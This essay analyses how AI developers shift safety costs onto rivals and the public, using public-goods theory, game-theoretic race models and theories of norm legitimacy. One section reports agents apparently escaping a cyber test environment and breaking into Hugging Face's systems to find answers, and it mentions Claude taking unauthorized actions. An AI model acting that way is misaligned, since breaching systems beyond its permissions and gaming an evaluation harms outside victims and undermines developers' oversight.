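# Norms against shifting AI safety costs onto rivals and the public

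## What safety costs are and how they are passed to others

Safety costs include the time and computing power used for tests, the work of engineers who fix security holes instead of building products, and the revenue lost while a model is held back from release. A developer that bears these costs while its rivals do not may fall behind. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, wrote that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it was making such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories kept comparable standards. It asked for shared standards so that developers who take more care do not fall behind their rivals.

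A safety cost here is whatever a developer or government gives up to reduce AI risk, whether time, computing power, staff, revenue or strategic advantage. Bearing that cost is called restraint, and refusing to bear it while others do, or while others expect it, is called defection. Cost shifting means leaving rivals or the public to bear a safety cost, or the harm that follows when nobody bears it. Economists and philosophers have long studied situations in which many people benefit from something that only some of them contribute to. In AI, the question is whether a shared sense of who should fairly bear safety costs can stop developers and governments from shifting them onto others, given that some have much more to lose than others.

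### What developers give up

Company leaders talk most about delay. In November 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, put off training its next model by at least six weeks, a delay its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called "very substantial" (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). His reason, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, is that American AI companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese models by more than a year. A six-week delay is nearly half of a three-month lead.

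Anthropic moved around 150 product engineers to its security, reliability and privacy teams, and its product teams stopped developing new features in the meantime, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each team had to meet set security criteria before its members could return to their old work. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security* reports that by the end of November the company had moved more than 100 additional employees to safety work and said it had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. These headcounts are a poor guide to the financial cost, since much of the loss comes from features that were not built.

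Testing uses computing power as well as staff. A processor running safety tests on one model cannot train the next model or answer customers' requests at the same time, so testing displaces other work even when the developer already owns the hardware. Precautions around testing also slow other research. After its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into another company's systems in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) tightened the controls on its research infrastructure "at the cost of research velocity". It also deactivated and encrypted a prototype model that had taken part, and barred its researchers from using it. OpenAI had never meant to release that prototype, so the loss was to research. A developer loses revenue when it withholds a finished product or offers it first to a few selected partners.

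Disclosure is a less obvious cost. On 30 November OpenAI published figures on its progress over time in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, despite what it called their "competitive sensitivity". The figures give the public a common measure of progress, but they also let rivals see how fast OpenAI is moving. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that some safety measures also make AI systems more capable, so a developer that publishes its safety research may also help rivals improve their systems' capabilities.

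### Why the costs fall unevenly

A leader that waits six weeks gives up part of its lead, while a follower may lose customers it was about to win or its chance of catching up. Leaders tend to meet new risks before anyone has written tests for them, and what they publish saves work for those behind. Still, Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that a leader also gets more in return, because its example has more influence on the rest of the industry. He writes that Anthropic has at many points given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He gives no figure for the sacrifice, and as Anthropic's CEO he has an interest in the claim.

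Many safety costs are roughly fixed, which makes them harder for small firms to bear. A competent security team costs about the same whether the company has a thousand customers or a hundred million. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, has about 200 staff, according to *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), a Russian-language report of its chief executive's interview with CNN. The 150 engineers whom Anthropic reassigned would be three-quarters of that staff. But most small firms do not train the most powerful models, and a sensible rule would spare them many of the safety costs that come with training them.

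Open-weight developers face a different problem because they publish their models' trained parameters, called weights, for anyone to download and run. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can limit access to selected partners, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if necessary. An open-weight developer can do none of this after release. To adopt a staged release, it would have to give up, at least temporarily, the openness it exists to provide. It also avoids the continuing expense of monitoring users, because it cannot see them. That expense, or the harm if nobody monitors, falls on whoever runs the model and on the public.

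Blomquist and colleagues describe a stark gap between the few countries that develop the most advanced AI and the many that mainly use what others have built. They worry that safety requirements could hold back the use of AI to reduce poverty in the poorer countries. They add that some safety measures require advanced AI, which suggests that a country or company far behind the leaders could not carry them out even if it were willing to pay.

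### Safety as a public good

In economics, a public good is something that is hard to exclude people from and that one person can use without leaving less for others. A stable climate is the usual example. Blomquist and colleagues contrast it with ocean fish, which can run out, and academic journals, which publishers can restrict access to. They suggest that protection from the harms of AI is a public good like a stable climate. If one laboratory's precautions prevent a disaster, everyone benefits, including its competitors, but the laboratory pays for those precautions from its own budget. Markets will therefore tend to supply too little protection.

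Free riding is taking the benefit of such a good without paying a fair share of its cost. The philosopher Juvshik explains it with the example of a city subway in *AI exemplifies the ‘free rider’ problem*. Everyone gains if everyone pays a little towards the trains, but each resident does better by riding the trains that others have paid for and keeping their own money. If all residents reason this way, there is no subway. Many philosophers think free riding is wrong as well as harmful, because the free rider fails to reciprocate what others have done.

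In 2023, after thousands of researchers and technology leaders had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, Juvshik treated AI itself as the public good. That seems to me the weaker part of his case, because AI companies charge for access and can cut customers off.

AI safety fits the definition better, but only in part. Customers will pay extra for a model that does not leak their files, so developers have their own reasons to supply that kind of safety. Free riding is a problem for the kinds of safety that mostly benefit people who are not customers, though it is not inevitable even there. Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states might sometimes act on AI like what the economist Mancur Olson called a "privileged group", whose members gain so much from a public good that they will provide it whatever others do.

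### How costs reach rivals and the public

The simplest way to shift a safety cost is to keep advancing while a rival pauses. The rival bears the cost of the delay, while the developer that continues can gain customers and catch up, and still benefits from whatever safety the pause produces. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, describes intense competitive pressure on each company and each country not to slow down alone. Leo Gao of OpenAI added, in a personal comment, that no actor is willing to stop unilaterally. OpenAI's own pause two months later suggests that he slightly overstated this, at least for temporary and partial stops.

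A developer that keeps working while a rival pauses for safety work is not shifting costs if it has already done that work itself. But rivals usually cannot tell whether it has, and a company that suspects others of free riding has less reason to keep bearing safety costs.

A developer can also save on precautions and leave the harm to outsiders. The usual worry is a model released after too little testing, but a model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with some of their usual safeguards switched off for the test. The models got out of the test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers. OpenAI was spending on one precaution, testing, but fell short on another, containment. Hugging Face bore the cost, though nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it meant to save money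 at Hugging Face's expense.

Hugging Face's staff responded around the clock, according to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). They rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced credentials and brought in outside forensic specialists. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity, which passed a little of the work to many people who had no part in the test. When staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The models were Anthropic's, according to Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026), and the team turned to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. A precaution that one developer had taken for good reasons therefore made more work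 for another developer's victim. Hugging Face said this was not an argument against such safeguards.

Others were harmed less. OpenAI's models got into four accounts on four other services, one belonging to a customer of Modal Labs, a computing platform. OpenAI's own costs included slower research, a locked-away prototype and outside advisers, and it gave Hugging Face access to its restricted cybersecurity programme. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked for much more, including $100 million worth of computing power to develop better defences. He also wanted complete records of what the models had done, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). In early August he said only that the two companies were having good talks. He ruled out a lawsuit, partly because a company of 200 people lacks the resources for long litigation against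 the largest developers.

A public interest law group sued instead in September, arguing that OpenAI "is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court to stop the agents from hacking again. OpenAI says the suit has no merit (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). Whatever the court decides, a victim that cannot afford to sue has little power to make the developer cover its losses.

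The remaining way to shift a cost is to support a rule whose costs will fall mostly on others. Who bears them depends largely on the rule's design. A ceiling on capability constrains whoever is closest to it, usually the leader. A fixed set of expensive tests is hardest on the firm with the least revenue, and critics of Amodei's proposals have asked whether tighter regulation would favour established companies. Blomquist and colleagues see a similar danger among states, where a great power might enforce standards that mainly serve its own interests and preserve its technological advantage.

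Amodei wants legal limits on the pace of AI development, which would bind his own company, Anthropic. He also wants the United States to keep its export controls on China while it seeks Chinese cooperation on safety, and those controls largely burden Chinese developers. He would justify this by arguing that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and for anyone who accepts that, the uneven burden is intended. It is useful to check how much a proposal would burden its proposer, but a rule that suits its backers can still be a good one.

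### Norms, laws, contracts and habits

A norm is a rule that people follow because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should. OpenAI showed restraint in September without the assurance that a working norm would have given it. It may well have thought that other laboratories ought to match its caution, but by its own account it did not know whether they did.

Unlike a norm, a law is made by a state, which can punish those who break it, whatever they expect of one another. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI argued for laws in June 2026, saying that democratic governments, not private companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules. A contract binds only the parties that agree to it, usually in exchange for something. If OpenAI agreed to supply Hugging Face with computing power, the agreement would settle one bill but create no duty for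 any other developer.

A norm is harder to distinguish from a habit that benefits the company. Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which responsible conduct spreads because it attracts people. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then almost always take more interest in the practice. A company that copies it only to attract recruits has a useful habit, and will drop it when recruits stop caring. But recruits may care because they think every AI company ought to behave this way, in which case the company's benefit depends on a norm held by the recruits rather than by the company.

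Restraint can pay in other ways. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced its six-week delay. This is weak evidence against the assumption that restraint always loses money, because the company had been public for only eleven days and a share price can move for many reasons on any one day. Norms matter when a developer would gain by defecting, since restraint that pays for itself doesn't need a norm.

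In those cases much depends on legitimacy, the belief among those bound by a rule that they ought to obey it, apart from fear or immediate gain. A company that thinks its rivals designed a testing rule to hurt it may comply while someone is watching and look for a way out afterwards. Much of the judgement about legitimacy will concern the burden-sharing rule, the principle for deciding what share of a common cost each party should carry. "Everyone waits six weeks" is a burden-sharing rule, and so is "whoever is furthest ahead waits longest". Delangue's request relies on the rule that whoever causes the harm should pay for the repair.

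## Why unequal costs lead competitors to defect

Whether a developer bears a safety cost depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do. Game theorists analyse such decisions by listing what each party would get from every combination of choices, then looking for an equilibrium, a combination in which nobody would gain by changing only their own choice. Much of the argument about AI safety is about whether developers face an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, developers will show restraint if they trust their rivals to do the same, but in a prisoner's dilemma each would still gain by defecting.

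### The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game

In a prisoner's dilemma, each party does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both end up worse off than if both had cooperated. *Safety and performance with competing managers*, an undated blog post on modelling AI governance, gives an example with two imaginary laboratories. Each can act safely and earn 1, or triple its earnings by taking a risk that has an even chance of wiping out the earnings of both. If only one takes the risk, it can expect 1.5 and its rival 0.5. If both do, their earnings survive only one time in four, and each can expect 0.75. Each laboratory therefore does better by taking the risk, whether its rival acts safely (1.5 rather than 1) or not (0.75 rather than 0.5). Both take it, and each can expect a quarter less than if both had acted safely. Promises would not help, because a laboratory that believed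 its rival's promise would still do better by breaking its own.

In an assurance game, each player does best by matching the other, restraining itself if its rival does and defecting if its rival defects. In the traditional story, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, though either can catch a hare alone. Hunting the stag together and hunting hares separately are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on whether each hunter expects the other to go after the stag. AI developers would be in this position if one developer's precautions did little good without the other's.

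A norm works most easily in an assurance game, because people who expect restraint from one another already have a reason to show it. In a prisoner's dilemma, the norm must also make defection less attractive, perhaps by damaging the defector's reputation. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) points out that any change to the payoffs that solves a prisoner's dilemma would also solve an assurance game, but the reverse is not true.

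### Two developers with unequal costs

Suppose developers A and B are each deciding whether to delay a model for testing. If both delay, they avoid an accident that would cost each of them 10. If only one delays, the accident still happens, and the one that defects takes business worth 3 from its rival. Delaying costs A 2 and B 9, perhaps because B is smaller and relies on the new model for most of its revenue. The table gives A's payoff first and then B's, relative to the outcome in which neither delays.

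| | B restrains | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 8, 1 | −5, 3 |
| A defects | 3, −12 | 0, 0 |

If A restrains, B gets 1 by restraining and 3 by defecting. If A defects, B gets −12 by restraining and 0 by defecting. So B defects whatever A does. A would restrain if B did, since it would get 8 rather than 3, but A can see that B will defect, so it defects too and gets 0 rather than −5. Both get 0, although joint restraint would have given them 9 in total. A has the incentives of an assurance game, but B has those of a prisoner's dilemma, and one such developer is enough to make both defect.

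Joint restraint fails here because the cost falls unevenly on the two developers. If they split the same total of 11 evenly, each would get 4.5 from joint restraint and only 3 from defecting alone, so joint restraint would be stable. A developer will match its rival's restraint as long as its own cost is no more than 7, which is the 10 it saves through joint restraint minus the 3 it could get by defecting. B's cost is 2 over that limit, and A's is 5 under it.

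A can therefore afford to offer B a side payment on condition that both restrain. B needs at least 2, which raises its payoff from joint restraint to the 3 it could get by defecting. A can pay at most 5, which lowers its own payoff to 3. At either end of this range, one developer is indifferent between restraining and defecting. With a payment of 3, A would get 5 and B would get 4. Where in the range the payment ought to fall is a question of fairness that can't be determined from these numbers. B also has a reason to exaggerate the cost of delay, because if it persuaded A that this cost was 11, A would think B needed at least 4.

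Even a payment within the range does not guarantee restraint. Because A pays only if both restrain, a developer that restrains alone still gets −5 or −12, so mutual defection remains an equilibrium. The payment turns the situation into an assurance game for both developers, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

Legal liability can also give B a reason to restrain, without a payment from A. Suppose the law made each developer pay a further 3 in damages if the accident happened. Joint restraint would then save each of them 13, raising A's payoff from it to 11 and B's to 4. B could get only 3 by defecting, so it would restrain if it expected A to. Mutual defection would be an equilibrium here too, because a developer that restrained alone would not prevent the accident or escape the damages.

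### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) is an early mathematical model of how competition might erode precautions. Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

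A success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0. When another team succeeds, the losers get 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. If e is 0, they do not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. When µ is high, skill counts for more than skimping on safety.

Consider first a race in which no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it, so its expected gain is ε × se/µ. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, where n is the number of teams, and in those cases it now runs an extra risk of ε. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the added risk, which happens when s = µ/(en). The probability of disaster is therefore

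1 − µ/(en)

as long as µ is less than en, and zero otherwise. More teams or more enmity make a disaster likelier, while a greater role for skill makes it less likely.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information, which raises the risk of disaster. For two teams with an enmity of 1 and a µ of 2, their formulas give no risk when nobody knows any capabilities, a risk of one in three when each team knows only its own, and five in twelve when all capabilities are public. With public capabilities, the leader knows how close its nearest rival is and cuts its precautions just enough to stay ahead. If its lead is 0.2, it chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Teams that know nothing about capabilities cannot respond to a close race this way. Complete ignorance is always safest in the model, although public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge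 when both enmity and µ are low.

Armstrong and colleagues' model reveals little about unequal safety costs, because it assumes that every team gives up the same amount of speed for the same amount of safety. The teams differ only in capability, and when capabilities are public, a wider gap between the top two makes the race safer by giving the leader room for precautions. Unequal costs have the opposite effect in the example of A and B, where one developer's high cost undermines restraint by both. The model also has each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond if a rival cuts corners.

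### Five factors that favour cooperation

In 2019 Askell and colleagues, who were then at OpenAI, took up the idea of a race to the bottom on safety and asked what would help companies avoid it. They worked from a general payoff table like the one for A and B, and identified five factors that give a company more reason to cooperate:

- high trust, meaning more confidence that the others will cooperate;
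- shared upside, when everyone gains more from mutual cooperation;
- low exposure, when a company loses less by cooperating alone;
- low advantage, when it gains less by exploiting the others' cooperation;
- shared downside, when mutual defection is worse for everyone.

Under their rule, a company should cooperate if cooperating has the higher expected value, given how likely it thinks the others are to do the same. Suppose developer A has promised developer B a side payment of 3, and B thinks A will restrain with probability p. B can expect 4p − 12(1 − p) from restraining and 3p from defecting, so it should restrain only if p is above 12/13, or about 92%. A needs to be only about 71% confident that B will restrain. A larger payment lowers the confidence B needs but raises the confidence A needs, and even the best compromise, a payment of a little over 4, requires each to be about 85% sure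 of the other. The liability rule reduces A's threshold to 38% but leaves B's at 92%.

So a payment in the workable range can still fail because B does not trust A enough. B's main difficulty is that it would lose 12 if it restrained alone. A large developer that wants a smaller one to join may have to make a visible, binding commitment to restraint first, as well as offer money.

In a footnote, Askell and colleagues say that redistribution makes cooperation more likely when cooperation raises the total but does not leave every party better off. The example of A and B suggests that redistribution is also needed in some cases where every party gains from cooperating. B gains 1 from joint restraint even without a payment, but it still defects because it could get 3 by doing so.

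They also explain why companies in older industries, such as pharmaceuticals, do not all race to the bottom. They think the most plausible reason is that regulation, liability and customers make those companies bear more of the cost of their own failures. Their analysis assumes that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they admit may not be true of AI. They treat companies as pure profit-seekers in order to study a bad case, and they note that a company may defect unintentionally because it has underestimated a risk. Dealing with the same rivals repeatedly generally makes cooperation easier, so a single-round example like that of A and B probably overstates how likely companies are to defect.

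### Race models of 2025 and 2026

In several recent models, the type of game depends on the circumstances. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. Each must decide whether to pause work on artificial superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all economically relevant work) or race on with a 15% risk of catastrophe. The choice depends on the size of the lead, the advantage of winning, uncertainty about whether anyone can build such a system, and how bad each state thinks a loss of control would be.

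When the states are nearly level and neither fears catastrophe enough to pause, both race. When both fear it enough, each pauses whatever the other does. At some levels of fear in between, they are in an assurance game. The preprint also describes a case called Subversion, in which the frontrunner pauses but the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. The laggard's position is like B's, but the frontrunner, unlike A, fears catastrophe so much that it pauses anyway. A smaller prize for winning and moderate uncertainty about the technology each leave more room for a stable pause. The preprint has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. The 15% is the authors' own estimate from expert surveys, so the boundaries between these cases are rough.

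Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two profit-maximising firms that can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed, g, below the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's own progress raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers that profit at rate β. The risk of disaster can rise as the race goes on. They summarise it as an effective hazard, the constant rate of disaster that would give racing the same value.

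Pacing means keeping the frontier in step with safety. The firms cannot sustain it if the effective hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard is above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium but always racing is not. Between those values both are equilibria, so the same two firms might race or pace depending on what they expect of each other. With α at 2, β at 1 and g at one half, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. In one case with a hazard of 0.9, a firm slightly ahead of a rival that always races would lose about 1.5% of its expected profit by slowing down until the rival caught up. If it expected the rival to pace with it afterwards, slowing down would raise its expected profit. If capability is already far ahead of safety, waiting costs too much and the firms keep racing, even when they would have paced from an earlier start.

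Fudenberg and Koh also reach a different conclusion about information. When firms can hide their internal models until release, a firm can speed up unnoticed and build a lead before its rival responds. At intermediate levels of risk, firms sustain pacing only if this delay is short enough, so disclosure makes restraint easier. In *Racing to the Precipice*, by contrast, teams with information know how close the race is but cannot respond to a defection, because they choose only once. AI developers release new models repeatedly and can change their plans in response to rivals, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for disclosure is more relevant to them.

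Recent models also differ in who suffers from a failure. In the game described in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a company advances 1 step in a round by developing safely, at a cost, or 1.5 steps by developing unsafely. In the two-company version, unsafe development gives a higher payoff in every round, whatever the rival does. At the end, the winner faces a risk of a setback that grows with the number of its own unsafe choices, so a company's recklessness endangers mainly itself.

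*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories, where a catastrophe at any one destroys what all three stand to gain. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, laboratories that race get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, they take 69 months and the chance falls to 6%.

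The gap arises because a racing laboratory requires a larger safety gain before it will wait another month. Under the common rule, another month's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the cumulative danger by at least 0.25 percentage points, enough to make up for receiving the profits later. A racing laboratory waits only if the delay lowers the danger by at least 8.3 points. Of the increase, 0.5 points arise because each laboratory counts only its own third of the danger that its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from the contest for commercial leadership.

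These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He set the strength of the contest so that racing laboratories would spend half their computing power on capability research, and that choice mostly explains the contest's large share. When he lowers the chance of catastrophe to 25%, a racing laboratory demands about 7 times what the common rule requires, instead of 33 times.

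None of this recent work deals fully with unequal costs. Gan's laboratories are identical, and the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model differ only in how far along they are. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which studies a race like that between the United States and China, also assumes two symmetric players, a limitation its authors acknowledge. Roussel and colleagues come closest by including a laggard that differs from the frontrunner in capability, but they do not give it a higher cost of pausing.

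Gan finds that when a single laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%. The industry then gets 27% of the risk reduction that the rule would bring if it bound everyone. One laboratory's restraint therefore reduces risk, unlike in the example of A and B, where it achieves nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that restraint by either A or B alone saved each of them 2.7 instead of nothing. A lone defector would then get 5.7, its old 3 plus the 2.7 from its rival's restraint. To keep both from defecting, joint restraint would have to give each of them at least 5.7, or 11.4 in total, but it is worth only 9, so no side payment could work. The same is true whenever restraint by one developer saves each of them more than 1.5, because any payment large enough to keep B from defecting would leave A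 better off defecting.

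## What makes a burden-sharing norm legitimate

When no side payment can make both A and B better off with restraint, joint restraint needs either an outside penalty, such as damages after an accident, or people at B who care about something besides the payoffs. Theories of norms and legitimacy are attempts to explain how people come to follow a rule that works against their immediate interest.

### From knowing a rule to accepting it

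In *The Rules We Live By* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri sets out the conditions under which people follow a social norm. They know that the rule exists and applies to their situation. They also believe that enough other people follow it (an empirical expectation) and that enough other people expect them to follow it (a normative expectation). Given those beliefs, they prefer to comply. For some people the beliefs are enough, while others must also think that someone might punish or reward them.

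People keep a habit whether or not others share it. People in Pittsburgh expect their neighbours to wear coats in winter, but would go on wearing coats if the neighbours stopped. Similarly, a laboratory that fears thieves would go on guarding its models' weights even if other laboratories stopped.

By Bicchieri's definition, a norm can exist even if nobody follows it. If several developers would each pause provided the others did, but each doubts that the others would, the norm exists but nobody pauses. Such doubts can be mistaken. Bicchieri cites interviews from the early 1970s in which every landlord questioned in Oregon was willing to rent to an unmarried couple, but the landlords guessed that only half of the others would be. News coverage can also strengthen these doubts. When OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had slowed its training, PYMNTS ran the headline *OpenAI Slams the Brakes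 as Meta Floors the Gas*. Readers who believed it had less reason to think that restraint was common practice, whatever Meta was doing.

Bicchieri argues that a norm of cooperation effectively turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game for those who follow it. If their expectations are met, they prefer mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, then defecting alone, and still rank cooperating alone last.

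In the original table, B gains 2 by defecting while A restrains, so B would restrain if its managers regarded breaking a norm that A was keeping as equivalent to a loss of more than 2. A side payment of the same size would also work, but a sense of obligation costs A nothing, so it can succeed where payments fail. For example, when restraint by either developer alone saves each of them 2.7, A can afford to pay B at most 2.3, which is 2.4 less than B would need to restrain. A sense of obligation worth 2.4 to B would make up the difference.

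Obligation does less to relieve B's fear of restraining alone. Even if B's managers thought breaking the norm was as bad as the accident itself, a loss of 10, with the original table's payoffs they would still need to be at least 60% sure that A would restrain. Bicchieri expects norm-followers in general to weigh such probabilities, and to start considering defection again after seeing someone else defect.

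The last step is to accept that the others' expectation is reasonable. People may also comply because they fear punishment or want to please, but Bicchieri points out that these motives weaken when nobody can see what they do. A developer can work on a model in private for months before releasing it, so its compliance during that time depends heavily on whether it accepts the expectation. People who accept an expectation may still be tempted not to meet it, but they feel they need a good reason, and they usually think others would be entitled to criticise or punish them.

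Whether people accept a norm depends on how others behave. Bicchieri imagines a man who has met so many liars that he expects more dishonesty, though others expect him to tell the truth. He would probably consider their expectation illegitimate and feel no guilt about lying. A developer whose rivals had all broken a pause might feel the same way about a demand to keep pausing.

People can also avoid the situations in which a norm applies. Bicchieri cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a starving people in Uganda, repaired leaking roofs at night so that nobody could offer help they would later have to return. A developer that must pause whenever its tests reveal a danger has a similar reason to avoid running the tests.

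Bicchieri's theory is about individuals. Although a company cannot feel guilt, its executives, directors and engineers can. But they may disagree about what the company owes its rivals, and they answer to investors who may not accept the norm at all.

### Franck's test of a rule

States often comply with international law even though no world government enforces it. Franck's *Fairness in International Law and Institutions* attributes this partly to four properties that give a rule "compliance pull": determinacy, symbolic validation, coherence and adherence. The rule "pause when safety lags capability" is a good one to test against these properties because at least one AI company already professes something close to it. EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, justified the August slowdown by citing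 the company's commitment to intervene when its models' capabilities begin to outpace its ability to ensure their safety.

Determinacy is the clarity of a rule's meaning. Franck compares two treaty definitions of the continental shelf, the seabed over which a coastal state has rights. A 1958 treaty extended the shelf to a depth of 200 metres or, beyond that, to wherever the water was shallow enough for anyone to exploit the seabed's resources. Better drilling equipment could therefore move the boundary, so Franck thinks the treaty in a sense established no rule at all. A 1982 treaty used distances from the coast, the thickness of sedimentary rock and an outer limit. This definition is more complicated but leaves much less room for dispute.

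The pause sentence has the same weakness as the 1958 definition. It does not specify what must stop, who measures the lag, how large the lag must be or when work may resume, so a developer can sincerely claim that its safety work has kept up. OpenAI's internal rule for serious security alerts is much clearer. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI expects its staff to pause the affected activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false positive. An outsider with access to the records could check whether staff had complied. But the rule covers only one company, and it is easier to make precise because it stops only the affected activity.

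Clear wording can restrain even a party that judges its own case. When Nicaragua sued the United States in the 1980s, partly over the mining of its harbours, the United States could have ended the case by declaring the matter "domestic", because it had reserved the right to decide that for itself. Its lawyers instead raised weaker objections, all of which the International Court of Justice rejected. According to Franck, no lawyer wanted to stand before the judges and call attacks on another country's harbours a domestic matter. "Safety" and "capability" are much vaguer, so a developer could claim without embarrassment that its safety work was keeping pace with its capabilities.

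A precise norm can impose unequal burdens. It is easy to check whether everyone has waited six weeks, but the same delay may cost A 2 units and B 9. Requiring everyone to bear a fair share allows for this difference, but leaves A and B to argue about what is fair. Franck likewise observes that a standard of "fair compensation" is less determinate than a fixed sum.

Symbolic validation comes from signs that a rule belongs to an established order, such as rituals, titles and great age. United Nations peacekeepers are lightly armed and often outnumbered, yet Franck argues that stronger forces are inhibited by the authority their blue helmets represent. The pause sentence has few such signs. The AI company employees who signed the July statement on pacing gave the general idea some standing, but the rule is new and no recognised institution declares when a pause begins or ends. Symbols can also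 lose their value. Franck thinks this happens when peacekeepers end up fighting as another party to a war, and it could happen to pauses if companies often announced them and then carried on much as before.

The pause sentence does better on coherence, which means that a rule treats like cases alike and makes exceptions only on principle. Franck's example of an incoherent rule is one that forgives the debts of countries whose names begin with the letters A to M. He contrasts it with world trade law, under which members must normally give all their trading partners the same terms but may favour products from the poorest countries. Franck considers this exception coherent because the trade system exists to increase trade for everyone, and equal terms were holding the poorest countries back.

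As worded, the pause sentence applies to any developer whose safety work has fallen behind. In the original example, the accident happens unless both developers delay. Exempting B because it would lose more from delay would therefore defeat the rule's purpose, even though the exemption might resemble the one for poor countries. A coherent rule would reduce B's loss, perhaps through a side payment, but still require it to delay. An exemption would make more sense for a small firm whose models could not cause the accident.

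Adherence is a rule's connection to a community's wider rules about how to make, interpret and apply rules. Franck argues that states consider themselves bound by their treaties, even if they never ratified the treaty that requires this, because keeping agreements is part of belonging to the community of states. AI developers have no equivalent body of rules for deciding who may adopt the pause sentence or how to settle a dispute about it. Altman's call for common safety standards across the industry, which EdexLive also reports, would immediately raise these questions. Franck accepts that isolated arrangements can often bind the parties that make them, so two laboratories might keep an agreement to pause, but a third would have little reason to think the agreement applied to it.

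### Fair procedure and the right to rule

Franck draws on the psychologist Tom Tyler's research into why Americans obey the law. Tyler distinguishes people who obey a law because they think it is just from people who obey because they think the authority behind it has a right to decide. A burden-sharing rule may need the support of people who do not think it is just, since a developer that gives up 9 while its rival gives up 2 may always feel unfairly treated.

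Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, treat legitimacy as a combination of a felt obligation to obey an authority and trust in it. They say people judge whether a procedure is fair by whether they had a say, whether the decision-maker was neutral, whether the authority earned their trust, and whether it treated them with respect. For B, having a say would mean a chance to explain its costs before anyone settled the rule. B has a reason to exaggerate those costs, so someone would need to check its explanation, and neutrality would require that someone other than A do it. B would have grounds to distrust a body run by the leading laboratories even if that body arrived at the right figure.

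Tyler's *Legitimacy and Criminal Justice* argues that deterrence is costly and does little to secure compliance. Tyler and Mentovich add that threats can undermine people's own commitment to a rule. Scott and Stephan's *Self-Enforcing International Agreements and the Limits of Coercion* raises a similar concern about agreements between states, citing some evidence from private contracts that coercive penalties crowd out voluntary compliance. AI companies may still need penalties, because Tyler writes about people dealing with the police and the courts, whose authority most of them already recognise, and few of them would lose a market by obeying.

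Buchanan and Keohane, in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, distinguish normative legitimacy, which is an institution's right to rule, from sociological legitimacy, which is a widespread belief that it has that right. This belief can be wrong. Only the belief can change a developer's conduct, but normative legitimacy matters to everyone else, because the leading laboratories might all accept a rule that saved them money and left the public to bear the harm.

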